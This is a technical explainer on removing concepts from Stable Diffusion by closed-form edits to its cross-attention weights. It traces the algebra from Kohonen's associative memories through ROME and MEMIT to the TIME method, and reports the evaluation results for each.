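# Closed-form and cross-attention editing for removing concepts from image generators

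## How a prompt reaches the image, and what it means to erase a concept

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Concept erasure alters such a model so that it stops producing pictures of a chosen thing, such as a living painter's style, a celebrity's face or nudity. Developers train these models on images and captions scraped from the web, from which the models learn to reproduce copyrighted styles and explicit or private material (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

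Closed-form editing methods erase concepts quickly. The editor chooses which words should lose their usual visual meaning, solves a linear-algebra problem with an exact formula for its answer, and overwrites a few of the model's weight matrices with the result. How a prompt becomes an image explains why such a small change can remove a concept from the pictures, and why it may still leave the concept in the model.

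Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. Newer generators produce far better images, but anyone can download this one and examine its parts.

### From words to 77 vectors

A tokenizer cuts a prompt into tokens, pieces of text that each have an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to match captions to images (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). It has 49,152 entries, so a common word gets one token while an unusual surname may take several. *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "a man riding a bicycle", which becomes a start token, five word tokens and an end token, followed by 70 more copies of the end token to pad the sequence to its fixed length of 77.

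Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's pretrained text encoder. The encoder has 12 blocks, and in each block the tokens exchange information through self-attention. A mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The encoder outputs 77 text embeddings, written $c_1, \dots, c_{77}$, each a vector of 768 numbers.

Because of the mask, the embedding of "man" contains no trace of "bicycle", which comes after it. The end token comes after every word, so its embedding carries information from the whole prompt. CLIP's training strengthens this, since Radford and colleagues used only the end token's vector to represent a caption. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that CLIP's text encoder lacks the padding mask that would normally keep filler tokens empty. The padding copies, which follow the end token, therefore carry the prompt's meaning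 too. In this example, "bicycle" can reach the image through 72 of the 77 vectors: its own, the end token's and all 70 copies.

Experiments suggest that the image depends heavily on those last vectors. Zhang and colleagues got a similar picture from a single end-token embedding. In *Padding Tone* (2025), which tested the later Stable Diffusion 2, images made from the end token alone scored 0.31 for their match to the prompt, against 0.33 with all the embeddings. Kim and No (2026) tested version 1.4 itself in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*. When they zeroed the word embeddings, the new image still resembled the old one, with an average similarity of 0.42 on a copy-detection scale where they treat anything above 0.5 as a copy. When they zeroed the end and padding embeddings instead, similarity fell to 0.04. Their prompts were unusual in that they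 make the model reproduce a training image, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary prompts. Still, an edit aimed only at the vector for "bicycle" would miss a good deal of information in the other tokens. Some newer models add another path for text, such as the second text encoder in *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023).

### From vectors to a picture

The picture starts as random noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) designed the architecture in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, and reduced the computation required by working on compressed images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and can reconstruct it, shrinks each side eightfold, so a 512-by-512 picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each point. This grid, called a latent, holds 1/48 as many numbers as the original.

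A second network, the U-Net, generates the latent. In training, the developers add noise to a latent, and the U-Net learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the text embeddings. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise and some of it is subtracted. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, reports evaluations with 50 such steps. The autoencoder's decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels.

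The U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) count 70 layers in the U-Net in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Some are residual layers, or ResNet blocks, which process image features locally. Others are self-attention layers, which let distant parts of the image influence one another. The text enters through the cross-attention layers. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) count 16 of these in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

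Each cross-attention layer has its own three matrices. One of them, $W_q$, acts on the image features $\varphi_j$ at each position $j$ of the grid. The key projection $W_k$ and the value projection $W_v$ act on the text embeddings:

$$q_j = W_q\,\varphi_j, \qquad k_i = W_k\,c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v\,c_i .$$

The layer compares each image position's query $q_j$ with each token's key $k_i$ by taking their dot product. It divides by $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the length of a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

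$$a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j^\top k_i/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_j^\top k_l/\sqrt{m})}, \qquad o_j = \sum_{i=1}^{77} a_{ji}\,v_i .$$

In matrix form this is $O = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{m})\,V$. The output $o_j$ is a weighted average of the tokens' values, which the U-Net passes to its next layers. A token's key therefore determines where in the picture the token has influence, and its value determines what it contributes there. At the positions where a wheel is forming, the weight on "bicycle" should be high, so its value vector makes up most of what the text adds.

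One more ingredient makes the picture follow the prompt closely. For version 1.4 the developers dropped the caption from 10% of the training examples, so the U-Net also learned to denoise without one. At each generation step it makes two predictions, one with the prompt's embeddings $c$ and one with those of an empty prompt, $c_\varnothing$. Classifier-free guidance combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t, c_\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, c_\varnothing)\big],$$

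where $z_t$ is the current latent and $s$ is the guidance scale, 7.5 in CompVis's sample code. The difference that the prompt makes gets multiplied by $s$. Both predictions come from the same U-Net, usually in one batch, as the code in *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* shows. An edit to $W_k$ or $W_v$ thus acts on the empty prompt as well, and an edit that disturbs the empty prompt's keys and values can disturb every image the model makes.

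### Why the key and value projections are convenient to edit

$W_k$ and $W_v$ take only text embeddings as input, so for a given prompt the keys and values stay the same for every random seed and through all 50 steps. Almost everything else in the U-Net depends on the half-finished picture, which changes with each seed and step. An editor who wants to change the effect of "bicycle" can therefore compute its embedding once and know exactly which vector these matrices will receive.

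The key and value projections are also plain matrix multiplications. To make the target concept, with embedding $c$, produce the keys and values of an anchor concept $c^*$ such as "vehicle", the editor needs a new matrix $W$ for each projection such that $Wc \approx W^{\text{old}}c^*$. This is a least-squares problem, which a formula can solve without gradient descent. Each of the 16 layers has two of these matrices, and the layers can be solved separately. Orgad and colleagues report that the 32 matrices hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters, which works out to roughly 19 million numbers. They edited all of them in about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

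The keys and values are linear in the text embedding, but the softmax and the rest of the U-Net, which come afterwards, are not. An edit that produces exactly the desired keys and values therefore doesn't determine what the image will look like.

$W_k$ and $W_v$ are convenient to edit, but the concept may be stored elsewhere. Basu and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where image generators store such knowledge. They corrupted the embedding of a word in the prompt with noise, copied one layer's activations back from an uncorrupted run, and checked whether the image matched the caption again. They found much of the knowledge spread over ResNet blocks and self-attention layers, outside cross-attention. Editing $W_k$ and $W_v$ changes the text information that reaches those layers but not the layers themselves.

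### Erased from the output, or from the model

In most of this literature, a concept counts as erased when the model no longer draws it in response to prompts for it. Kim and Qi write this condition as $SD(y_{\text{erase}}) \notin \{x_{\text{erase}}\}$, where $y_{\text{erase}}$ is a prompt containing the concept and $\{x_{\text{erase}}\}$ is the set of images typical of it. The condition describes only the model's outputs. Claiming that the model has also lost its knowledge of the concept is stronger and requires other evidence.

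Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* why a concept's absence from an image is weak evidence that the model has lost it. An unedited model draws something coherent even when the prompt is a random string of letters. So if the prompt is "image of a dog", a model that has lost the concept of a dog and one that merely fails to connect the word "dog" with it could both draw a coherent picture of something else. They distinguish guidance-based avoidance, where the edit steers generation away from an intact concept, from destruction-based removal, where the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept at all.

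Their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 covered ten objects and three art styles, and included Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a closed-form method from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023). When a prompt named the erased concept, a classifier recognised it in 4.4% of images. The figure rose to 71.2% with textual inversion, which searches for a text embedding that makes the edited model produce the concept. In another test, the original model did the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model did the rest. The concept appeared 62.1% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model.

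Even if a picture begun by the original model already contains the concept, that alone doesn't force the result. Gradient ascent, a different method that fine-tunes the model to make the concept less likely, brought the figure down to 3.2% from the same starting points. Some of that drop may reflect worse drawing overall, since gradient ascent also damaged the model more widely. Its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2%, against 75.0% for UCE. On this evidence, UCE is better described as avoidance than removal, because it satisfies the observable definition for direct prompts but leaves most of the ability to draw the concept intact.

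Other safeguards have their own weaknesses. Fine-tuning takes longer because it adjusts the weights over many gradient steps, but it can reach layers for which no formula exists. Filtering the training data is the earliest safeguard and is expensive to redo. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced explicit images even though it was trained on filtered data. Output filters inspect the finished picture, and a user who has the code can switch them off. A closed-form edit changes the weights themselves, so it can't be switched off in this way, but it doesn't affect copies of the original weights already in circulation.

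### How researchers score an edit

Orgad and colleagues adopted three criteria from work on editing language models, and these recur throughout the field. Efficacy is whether the edit works on the prompt or name the editor chose. Generality is whether it also works on synonyms and related prompts, so that removing "bicycle" also affects "a cyclist's bike". Specificity is whether it leaves everything else unchanged. Names make specificity hard to achieve. In an example from *MACE*, erasing the actor Paul Walker should not affect Paul Wesley. Generality and specificity conflict because an edit broad enough to cover every paraphrase tends to affect neighbouring concepts too.

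Several automatic measures stand in for these criteria.

- **CLIP score** is the similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for a text, often multiplied by 100. Researchers want it low between an erased concept's name and the resulting images, and high for ordinary captions.
- **FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones, using features from an image-recognition network; lower is better.
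- **LPIPS** measures the perceptual difference between two images, here usually the pictures that the original and the edited model make from the same prompt and seed. A low value is good for concepts that should survive and a high one for those that should go.
- **Classifier accuracy** is the share of images in which a separately trained classifier recognises the concept.
- **NudeNet counts** are the numbers of exposed body parts that the detector NudeNet finds in images made from the I2P prompts, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that came out of the *Safe Latent Diffusion* project.

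FID values from different papers are rarely directly comparable. For unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Orgad and colleagues report 12.67 and Gandikota and colleagues report 14.49, a larger gap than many edits cause. FID also measures a whole collection of images, so a model can keep a good score even if one neighbouring artist's style changes. LPIPS on that artist's prompts would detect the change.

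The measures can also rank the same methods differently. In Lu and colleagues' tests on direct prompts, the classifier detected the erased concept in 0.6% of images after gradient ascent and 4.4% after UCE, which favours gradient ascent. But the CLIP score was lower for UCE (22.4) than for gradient ascent (24.3), which favours UCE.

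## Weight matrices as memories: from Kohonen to ROME and MEMIT

The formulas for erasing concepts come from research that treats a weight matrix as a memory. Multiplying the matrix by one vector retrieves another vector, and an edit changes what a chosen vector retrieves. The idea dates from 1972. Researchers used it to edit an image generator in 2020, language models in 2022, and text-to-image models in 2023.

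### Storing pairs of vectors

A linear associative memory is a matrix $W$ meant to satisfy $Wk_i = v_i$ for every pair $(k_i, v_i)$ in a list, where the vector $k_i$ is called a key and the vector $v_i$ a value. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, built such a matrix by adding up the outer products $v_i k_i^\top$, each of which multiplies every entry of $v_i$ by every entry of $k_i$. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at the same construction from a neuroscience model in which the connection between two neurons changes in proportion to the product of their activities.

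In an associative memory, a key is the vector that the matrix takes as input. It is different from an attention key, which a cross-attention layer compares with its queries. The $k$ and $v$ in the formulas for ROME and MEMIT below are memory keys and memory values.

Retrieving the value for $k_j$ from Kohonen's sum gives

$$Wk_j = v_j\,(k_j^\top k_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i^\top k_j).$$

If the key has length 1, the first term is the correct value. The second term is crosstalk from the other pairs, and it is guaranteed to be zero only if the keys are orthogonal. For instance, the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a dot product of 0.6, so the first key retrieves $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$.

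A least-squares fit handles overlapping keys better. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, credit Kohonen with this step too. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, and choose the $W$ that minimises $\|WK - V\|^2$, the total squared error. The solution satisfies the normal equation

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top .$$

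In the example with two keys, the fitted matrix retrieves both values exactly. When there are more keys than the matrix has columns, an exact fit is usually impossible, and the best fit gives only $WK \approx V$.

### Changing one rule in an image generator

Bau and colleagues extended Kohonen's work on storing associations by asking how to overwrite one in an already trained network. They worked with GANs, an older kind of image generator that produces a picture in a single pass. Theirs did not use text prompts. They treated one convolutional layer as the memory. A key is the vector of features at one location in the picture, and its value is the small patch of features that the layer produces around that location. Similar places in different pictures have similar keys, so changing the value for one dome can also change domes in other pictures.

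Their solution changes the matrix only along a direction computed from the edited key and the statistics of all the other keys. Because the layer contains nonlinear steps after the matrix multiplication, no formula gives the rest of the update, so they found it by gradient descent.

Restricting the edit to one direction prevented much of the damage to the rest of the picture. When they replaced church domes with trees, the restricted edit altered 49% of the dome pixels as intended, and the rest of the picture changed by an LPIPS distance of 0.03. Optimising the same layer without the restriction altered 41% of the dome pixels and raised the distance to 0.45. They also used the method to remove watermarks. In 1,000 pictures from the original church model, they counted 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. After a rank-one update (a single outer product of two vectors),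 they found none. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the approach to image classifiers, for example to make a network treat wooden wheels as ordinary ones.

### ROME: one new fact, stored exactly

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, calling their method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In one example, they edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. They used causal tracing to choose where to edit, and it led them to the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. An MLP layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, which is the one ROME edits.

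The edit needs a key $k_*$ and a new value $v_*$. Meng and colleagues computed the key by running the model on "Space Needle" after each of 50 random snippets of text and averaging the matrix's input vectors. They used gradient descent to find a value that makes the model output "Paris", with a second term in the loss that discourages changes to the model's predictions about what the Space Needle is.

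The rest is algebra. Write $C = KK^\top$ for the stored keys, and assume that training left $W$ at the least-squares solution, so that $WC = VK^\top$. The new matrix $\hat W$ should minimise the same error subject to the hard constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives

$$L = \tfrac12\|\hat WK - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat Wk_* - v_*).$$

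Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero yields $\hat WC = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the old normal equation removes $V$:

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top .$$

Putting this into the constraint then fixes $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The editor needs only $C$, not the original keys and values, and Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text. The assumption about training is also unnecessary, because Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, derive the same formula from a different goal, keeping $\hat WK$ close to the old outputs $WK$.

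To see what $C$ protects, take any other key $k$ and compute how far the edit moves its output:

$$(\hat W - W)\,k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

The fraction is the share of the edit that also applies to $k$. Suppose keys have two entries, the stored keys use the first heavily and the second rarely, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. If $k_* = (1, 1)$, the key $(1, 0)$ receives 1% of the change and $(0, 1)$ receives 99%. If $C$ were the identity matrix, each would receive 50%. The covariance therefore concentrates the edit in directions that few stored keys use. This protects the stored keys on average but does not guarantee protection for any particular one, and a key unlike anything in the Wikipedia sample gets little protection. Some later language-model editors confine the update to the null space of the protected keys, so that these keys retrieve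 exactly what they did before.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements to which the original model assigned low probability. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, editing made the new answer more probable than the true one for 100% of the edited prompts, after rounding, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. On questions about neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer matched ROME on the edited prompts, but its score on neighbouring subjects fell to 40.4%.

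### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands at once. MEMIT drops ROME's hard constraint and minimizes the sum of squared errors over the old and new pairs together.

Let $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the old pairs, $K$ and $V$ the new ones, and let $C = K_0K_0^\top$. The normal equation for all the pairs together is

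$$(W + \Delta)(C + KK^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + VK^\top .$$

The old matrix satisfies $WC = V_0K_0^\top$. Subtracting that leaves $\Delta(C + KK^\top) = (V - WK)K^\top$. With $R = V - WK$ for the residual, the gap between the desired outputs and the current ones, the update is

$$\Delta = RK^\top(C + KK^\top)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change ROME's update, because $C^{-1}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. In MEMIT, the constant sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones. Meng and colleagues set $C = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$, where the average is taken over a text sample and $\lambda$ is about 15,000. Raising $\lambda$ improved specificity and lowered efficacy. If the average were the identity matrix, $C$ would be $\lambda I$, a plain ridge term.

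MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. After 10,000 edits to that model, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and accuracy on neighbouring subjects had fallen from 83.5% to 73.7%. After 10,000 successive edits, ROME scored about 50% on both measures.

It would be easy to blame that failure on the hard constraint, but Gupta and colleagues showed otherwise. They derived a version of ROME that imposes all the constraints in one batch,

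$$\Delta = R\,(K^\top C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top C^{-1},$$

and it performed much like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000. The likelier culprit is the repeated editing. Their formula does need two inverses. $C$ is invertible only if the protected keys include as many independent vectors as a key has entries, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and would be 768 for the text embeddings of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The inner matrix $K^\top C^{-1}K$ was often so close to singular that they added 0.1 to its diagonal, which strictly speaking makes the constraint soft again.

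*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent methods that first locate a fact in the network and then edit it there.

### How far a soft edit moves the output

MEMIT's compromise between old and new pairs means that an edited key doesn't quite retrieve its new value. For a single edit, the shortfall has an exact formula. Take one key $k$ with residual $r = v - Wk$, and define

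$$s = k^\top C^{-1}k .$$

The Sherman-Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of one outer product:

$$(C + kk^\top)^{-1} = C^{-1} - \frac{C^{-1}kk^\top C^{-1}}{1+s}.$$

Multiplying on the left by $k^\top$ gives $k^\top C^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{s}{1+s}\right) = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}}{1+s}$. MEMIT's update for one key is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{1+s}, \qquad \Delta k = \frac{s}{1+s}\,r .$$

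ROME's update is the same matrix with $s$ in place of $1+s$ in the denominator, so $\Delta k = r$ and the output reaches its target. The soft edit moves the output in the same direction but covers only $s/(1+s)$ of the distance, which is 90% at $s = 9$, half at $s = 1$, and 9% at $s = 0.1$.

The number $s$ is small when the protected keys have large components in the directions that the edited key lies in. Suppose the edited key $k$ has unit length, the protected set contains $m$ copies of it, and every other protected key is at right angles to it. Then $s = 1/m$, and the soft edit moves the output $1/(m+1)$ of the way from the old value to the new one, the same result as averaging $m$ copies of the old value with one copy of the new. So the more the protected concepts overlap with the target, the less a soft edit changes the target.

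MEMIT's settings imply a sizeable shortfall. Over keys from the text sample, $k^\top\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]^{-1}k$ averages the number of entries in a key, 16,384 in GPT-J. Dividing by MEMIT's setting of 15,000 gives $s \approx 1.1$, so one edit to one layer would move the output about halfway to its target. This is only a rough estimate, because keys for subject names may not be typical.

Yet Gupta and colleagues found almost no difference between the two objectives when they made single edits to one layer. The combined scores for GPT-J were identical, at 92.34. The largest gap was on paraphrases in Llama-2 7B, where the hard constraint succeeded 96.7% of the time and the soft one 91.7%. The scoring probably hides some of the shortfall, since an edit counts as successful once the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Images have no such threshold, so if the value for "bicycle" moves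 only halfway to the value for "vehicle", the image may still show parts of a bicycle, such as the handlebars.

### The same algebra in a text-to-image model

In cross-attention, the memory key is a text embedding $c$ and the matrix is $W_k$ or $W_v$. The word "key" is ambiguous for $W_k$, because the memory value that the matrix returns is an attention key. The asterisks can also mislead, because ROME's $k_*$ is the vector whose output changes and so corresponds to the target concept $c$, whereas $c^*$ is the anchor and only supplies the new value.

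Cross-attention is a simpler setting than a language model's MLP layer. No nonlinear function sits between the text encoder's output and the projection, so the encoder's output is itself the memory key. All the cross-attention layers receive the same text embeddings, and editing $W_k$ and $W_v$ doesn't change them, so an editor can solve each layer independently. In MEMIT, an edit to one layer changes the keys at the next, so Meng and colleagues had to recompute them after every layer.

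The desired value also requires no search, since the original matrix computes it from the anchor's embedding, written $v^* = W^{\text{old}}c^*$ in the notation of Gandikota and colleagues. ROME has to search for its value because copying the vector for the Eiffel Tower, for example, would transfer far more than the tower's location. In erasure, the editor wants the whole replacement. Skipping the search saves a lot of time, since finding the values took 6.5 of the 7.4 hours that MEMIT needed for 10,000 edits.

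A weakness of the borrowed value is that no step of the closed-form edit checks the resulting picture, whereas ROME's search checks that the model gives the intended answer. The language-model results don't support editing attention either, since MEMIT did considerably worse when Meng and colleagues applied it to attention layers instead of MLP layers. A method called ReFACT stays closer to the original ROME by applying it to the MLP layers of the text encoder.

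The spillover formula, $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$ divided by $s$, also applies to text embeddings. A large value means good generality if $k$ is the embedding of a synonym, but poor specificity if $k$ belongs to a neighbouring concept. The formula is the same in both cases, so the editor has to distinguish them by choosing which embeddings to redirect and which to protect.

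## TIME: redirecting a prompt with one least-squares solution

Orgad and colleagues brought this algebra to text-to-image models in 2023 with a method called TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing). An image model fills in whatever a prompt leaves open, so roses come out red unless the user asks for another colour. Orgad and colleagues call such defaults implicit assumptions, and they designed TIME to change them without making users write longer prompts. The same formula can also erase a concept if the editor redirects the concept's name to an anchor concept.

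### Pairing the tokens of two prompts

The editor writes a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses", which specifies the colour. After the edit, the model should respond to the source prompt as it used to respond to the destination prompt.

The text encoder turns both prompts into embeddings. TIME pairs each source embedding $c_i$ with the embedding $c_i^*$ of the same token in the destination prompt, so "roses" goes with the "roses" that follows "blue". TIME discards the embedding of "blue", which has no match in the source prompt. The destination embedding of "roses" still carries the colour, because the encoder mixes information from "blue" into every token after it.

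The tokens before "blue" have identical embeddings in both prompts because the encoder's mask keeps later words from affecting them. The edit's target for "a", "pack" and "of" is therefore the matrices' old output. The change comes from "roses", the end token and its padding copies, which are included because TIME pairs all 77 positions.

Orgad and colleagues add three variants of each prompt, beginning "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of", so one edit uses 4 × 77 = 308 pairs of embeddings. The original matrices turn each destination embedding into a target key $k_i^* = W_k^{\text{old}}c_i^*$ and a target value $v_i^* = W_v^{\text{old}}c_i^*$.

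### The loss and its minimum

The new value projection $W$ should minimise

$$L(W) = \sum_i \|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W^{\text{old}}\|_F^2 .$$

The first term measures how far the projected source embeddings are from their targets. The second is the ridge term, where the squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The key projection has the same loss with $k_i^*$ in place of $v_i^*$.

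At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$2\sum_i (Wc_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + 2\lambda\,(W - W^{\text{old}}) = 0 .$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on the left gives

$$W\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big) = \lambda W^{\text{old}} + \sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top ,$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the solution:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W^{\text{old}} + \sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

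The inverse exists for any positive $\lambda$. Without the ridge term, the inverse would not exist, because 308 embeddings cannot span a 768-dimensional space. Many different matrices would then fit the pairs equally well.

This is MEMIT's update with $C = \lambda I$, so it treats all directions alike.

Because $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$, the old matrix factors out of the solution:

$$W = W^{\text{old}}M, \qquad M = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i^*c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

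The embedding map $M$ depends only on text embeddings and $\lambda$, so it is the same for all 32 matrices. Editing all 32 has the same effect as leaving them unchanged and multiplying every text embedding by $M$ before it enters cross-attention.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings have two entries instead of 768, and the edit has a single pair, $c = (1, 0)$ and $c^* = (0, 1)$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. For one pair, the map simplifies to

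$$M = I + \frac{(c^* - c)\,c^\top}{\lambda + \|c\|^2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit in effect sends $c$ to $(0.09, 0.91)$, 91% of the way to $c^*$. The ridge term causes the remaining 9% gap.

Now take a neighbour $x = (0.8, 0.6)$, a concept that the editor never mentioned. The map moves it by

$$Mx - x = \frac{c^\top x}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}\,(c^* - c) = \frac{0.8}{1.1}\,(-1, 1),$$

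so it lands at $(0.07, 1.33)$. Its first entry has almost vanished, and the vector is a third longer than before. The neighbour has received most of an edit meant for something else, simply because its embedding overlaps with $c$.

Raising $\lambda$ might seem to be the remedy:

| $\lambda$ | Target $(1, 0)$ goes to | Neighbour $(0.8, 0.6)$ goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.07, 1.33) |
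| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.40, 1.00) |
| 10 | (0.91, 0.09) | (0.73, 0.67) |

A larger $\lambda$ protects the neighbour only by weakening the whole edit. In every row the neighbour moves 80% as far as the target, because raising $\lambda$ shrinks both movements by the same factor. This creates a trade-off between generality and specificity. A small $\lambda$ lets the edit reach both synonyms and neighbours, and raising it enough to protect the neighbours also keeps the edit from reaching the synonyms.

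The ridge term can't do better because it doesn't depend on which concepts exist. Write $e_j$ for the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\|W - W^{\text{old}}\|_F^2 = \sum_j \|We_j - W^{\text{old}}e_j\|^2 ,$$

so the penalty amounts to a request to preserve the outputs for 768 coordinate directions, each with the same weight. None of those directions is the embedding of an actual word. Gandikota and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes doctors female and may do the same to teachers. The ridge term has no entry for teachers, so it protects them no more than it protects a direction that no prompt ever uses.

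### How large λ has to be

In the example, $\lambda = 0.1$ is a tenth of $\|c\|^2 = 1$, but real embeddings are much longer. *GLIGEN* (2023), which introduced a method for controlling where Stable Diffusion places objects, reports an average length of 28.7 for the end token's embedding. An embedding of that length has a squared length of about 824. With one such embedding and $\lambda = 0.1$, the edit would cover 99.99% of the distance to the target, so the ridge term would have almost no effect.

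The repeated embeddings strengthen the edit further. "Roses" occurs in four versions of the prompt, and the end token and its padding copies account for about 280 of the 308 pairs. If these vectors have similar lengths, and those within each group point in roughly the same direction, the edit would move "roses" only halfway to its target at a $\lambda$ of about 3,300, and the padding only halfway at about 230,000. This rough estimate suggests that $\lambda$ should matter little until it reaches the thousands.

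That is roughly what Orgad and colleagues saw when they tried values from 0.01 to 100,000 on eight prompt pairs set aside for tuning:

| $\lambda$ | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10,000 lowered generality by 18.5 points and raised specificity by about one point. As in the two-dimensional example, a stronger penalty mostly weakened the edit. TIME uses $\lambda = 0.1$ because it gave the highest harmonic mean of the two scores, 66.6%. Below 0.01, the formula became numerically unstable because the matrix it inverts is close to singular. In directions that the embeddings don't span, only $\lambda$ contributes to that matrix.

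The TIME paper used the same eight prompt pairs to check its other design choices. Editing only the value projections lowered generality to 59.8% and raised specificity to 69.4%, so changing the keys as well makes the edit stronger and less selective. The three extra phrasings hardly helped, since the best harmonic mean without them was 66.3%. With so few pairs, differences of a point or two mean little.

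### The TIMED experiment

To test the method, Orgad and colleagues created TIMED, a dataset of 147 entries. One entry changes "A dog" into "A green dog". The edit should also affect five positive prompts, such as "A puppy" and "A chihuahua", but leave five negative prompts, such as "A cat" and "A wolf", unchanged.

They first checked whether unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw the desired result when the prompt explicitly described it. They dropped any entry for which CLIP detected the requested attribute in fewer than 80% of the images, leaving 104 entries. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model and generated 24 images per test prompt. They then used CLIP to classify each image as a better match for the plain description or the one with the new attribute, such as "A cat" or "A green cat".

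| | Unedited model | After TIME | Unedited model, attribute written in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% | not applicable |
| FID | 12.67 | 12.10 | not applicable |
| CLIP score | 31.24 | 30.88 | not applicable |

The edit is impressively effective for one that takes about 0.4 seconds, but it also changes images from negative prompts, which are related prompts it should leave alone. CLIP matched 9.9% of these images to the description with the new attribute before the edit and 31.7% after it.

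FID and CLIP score barely reflect this damage because few of the captions used to compute them for the "green dog" model would have mentioned a cat or a wolf. Orgad and colleagues used 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and divided them among the 104 edited models, about 289 to each.

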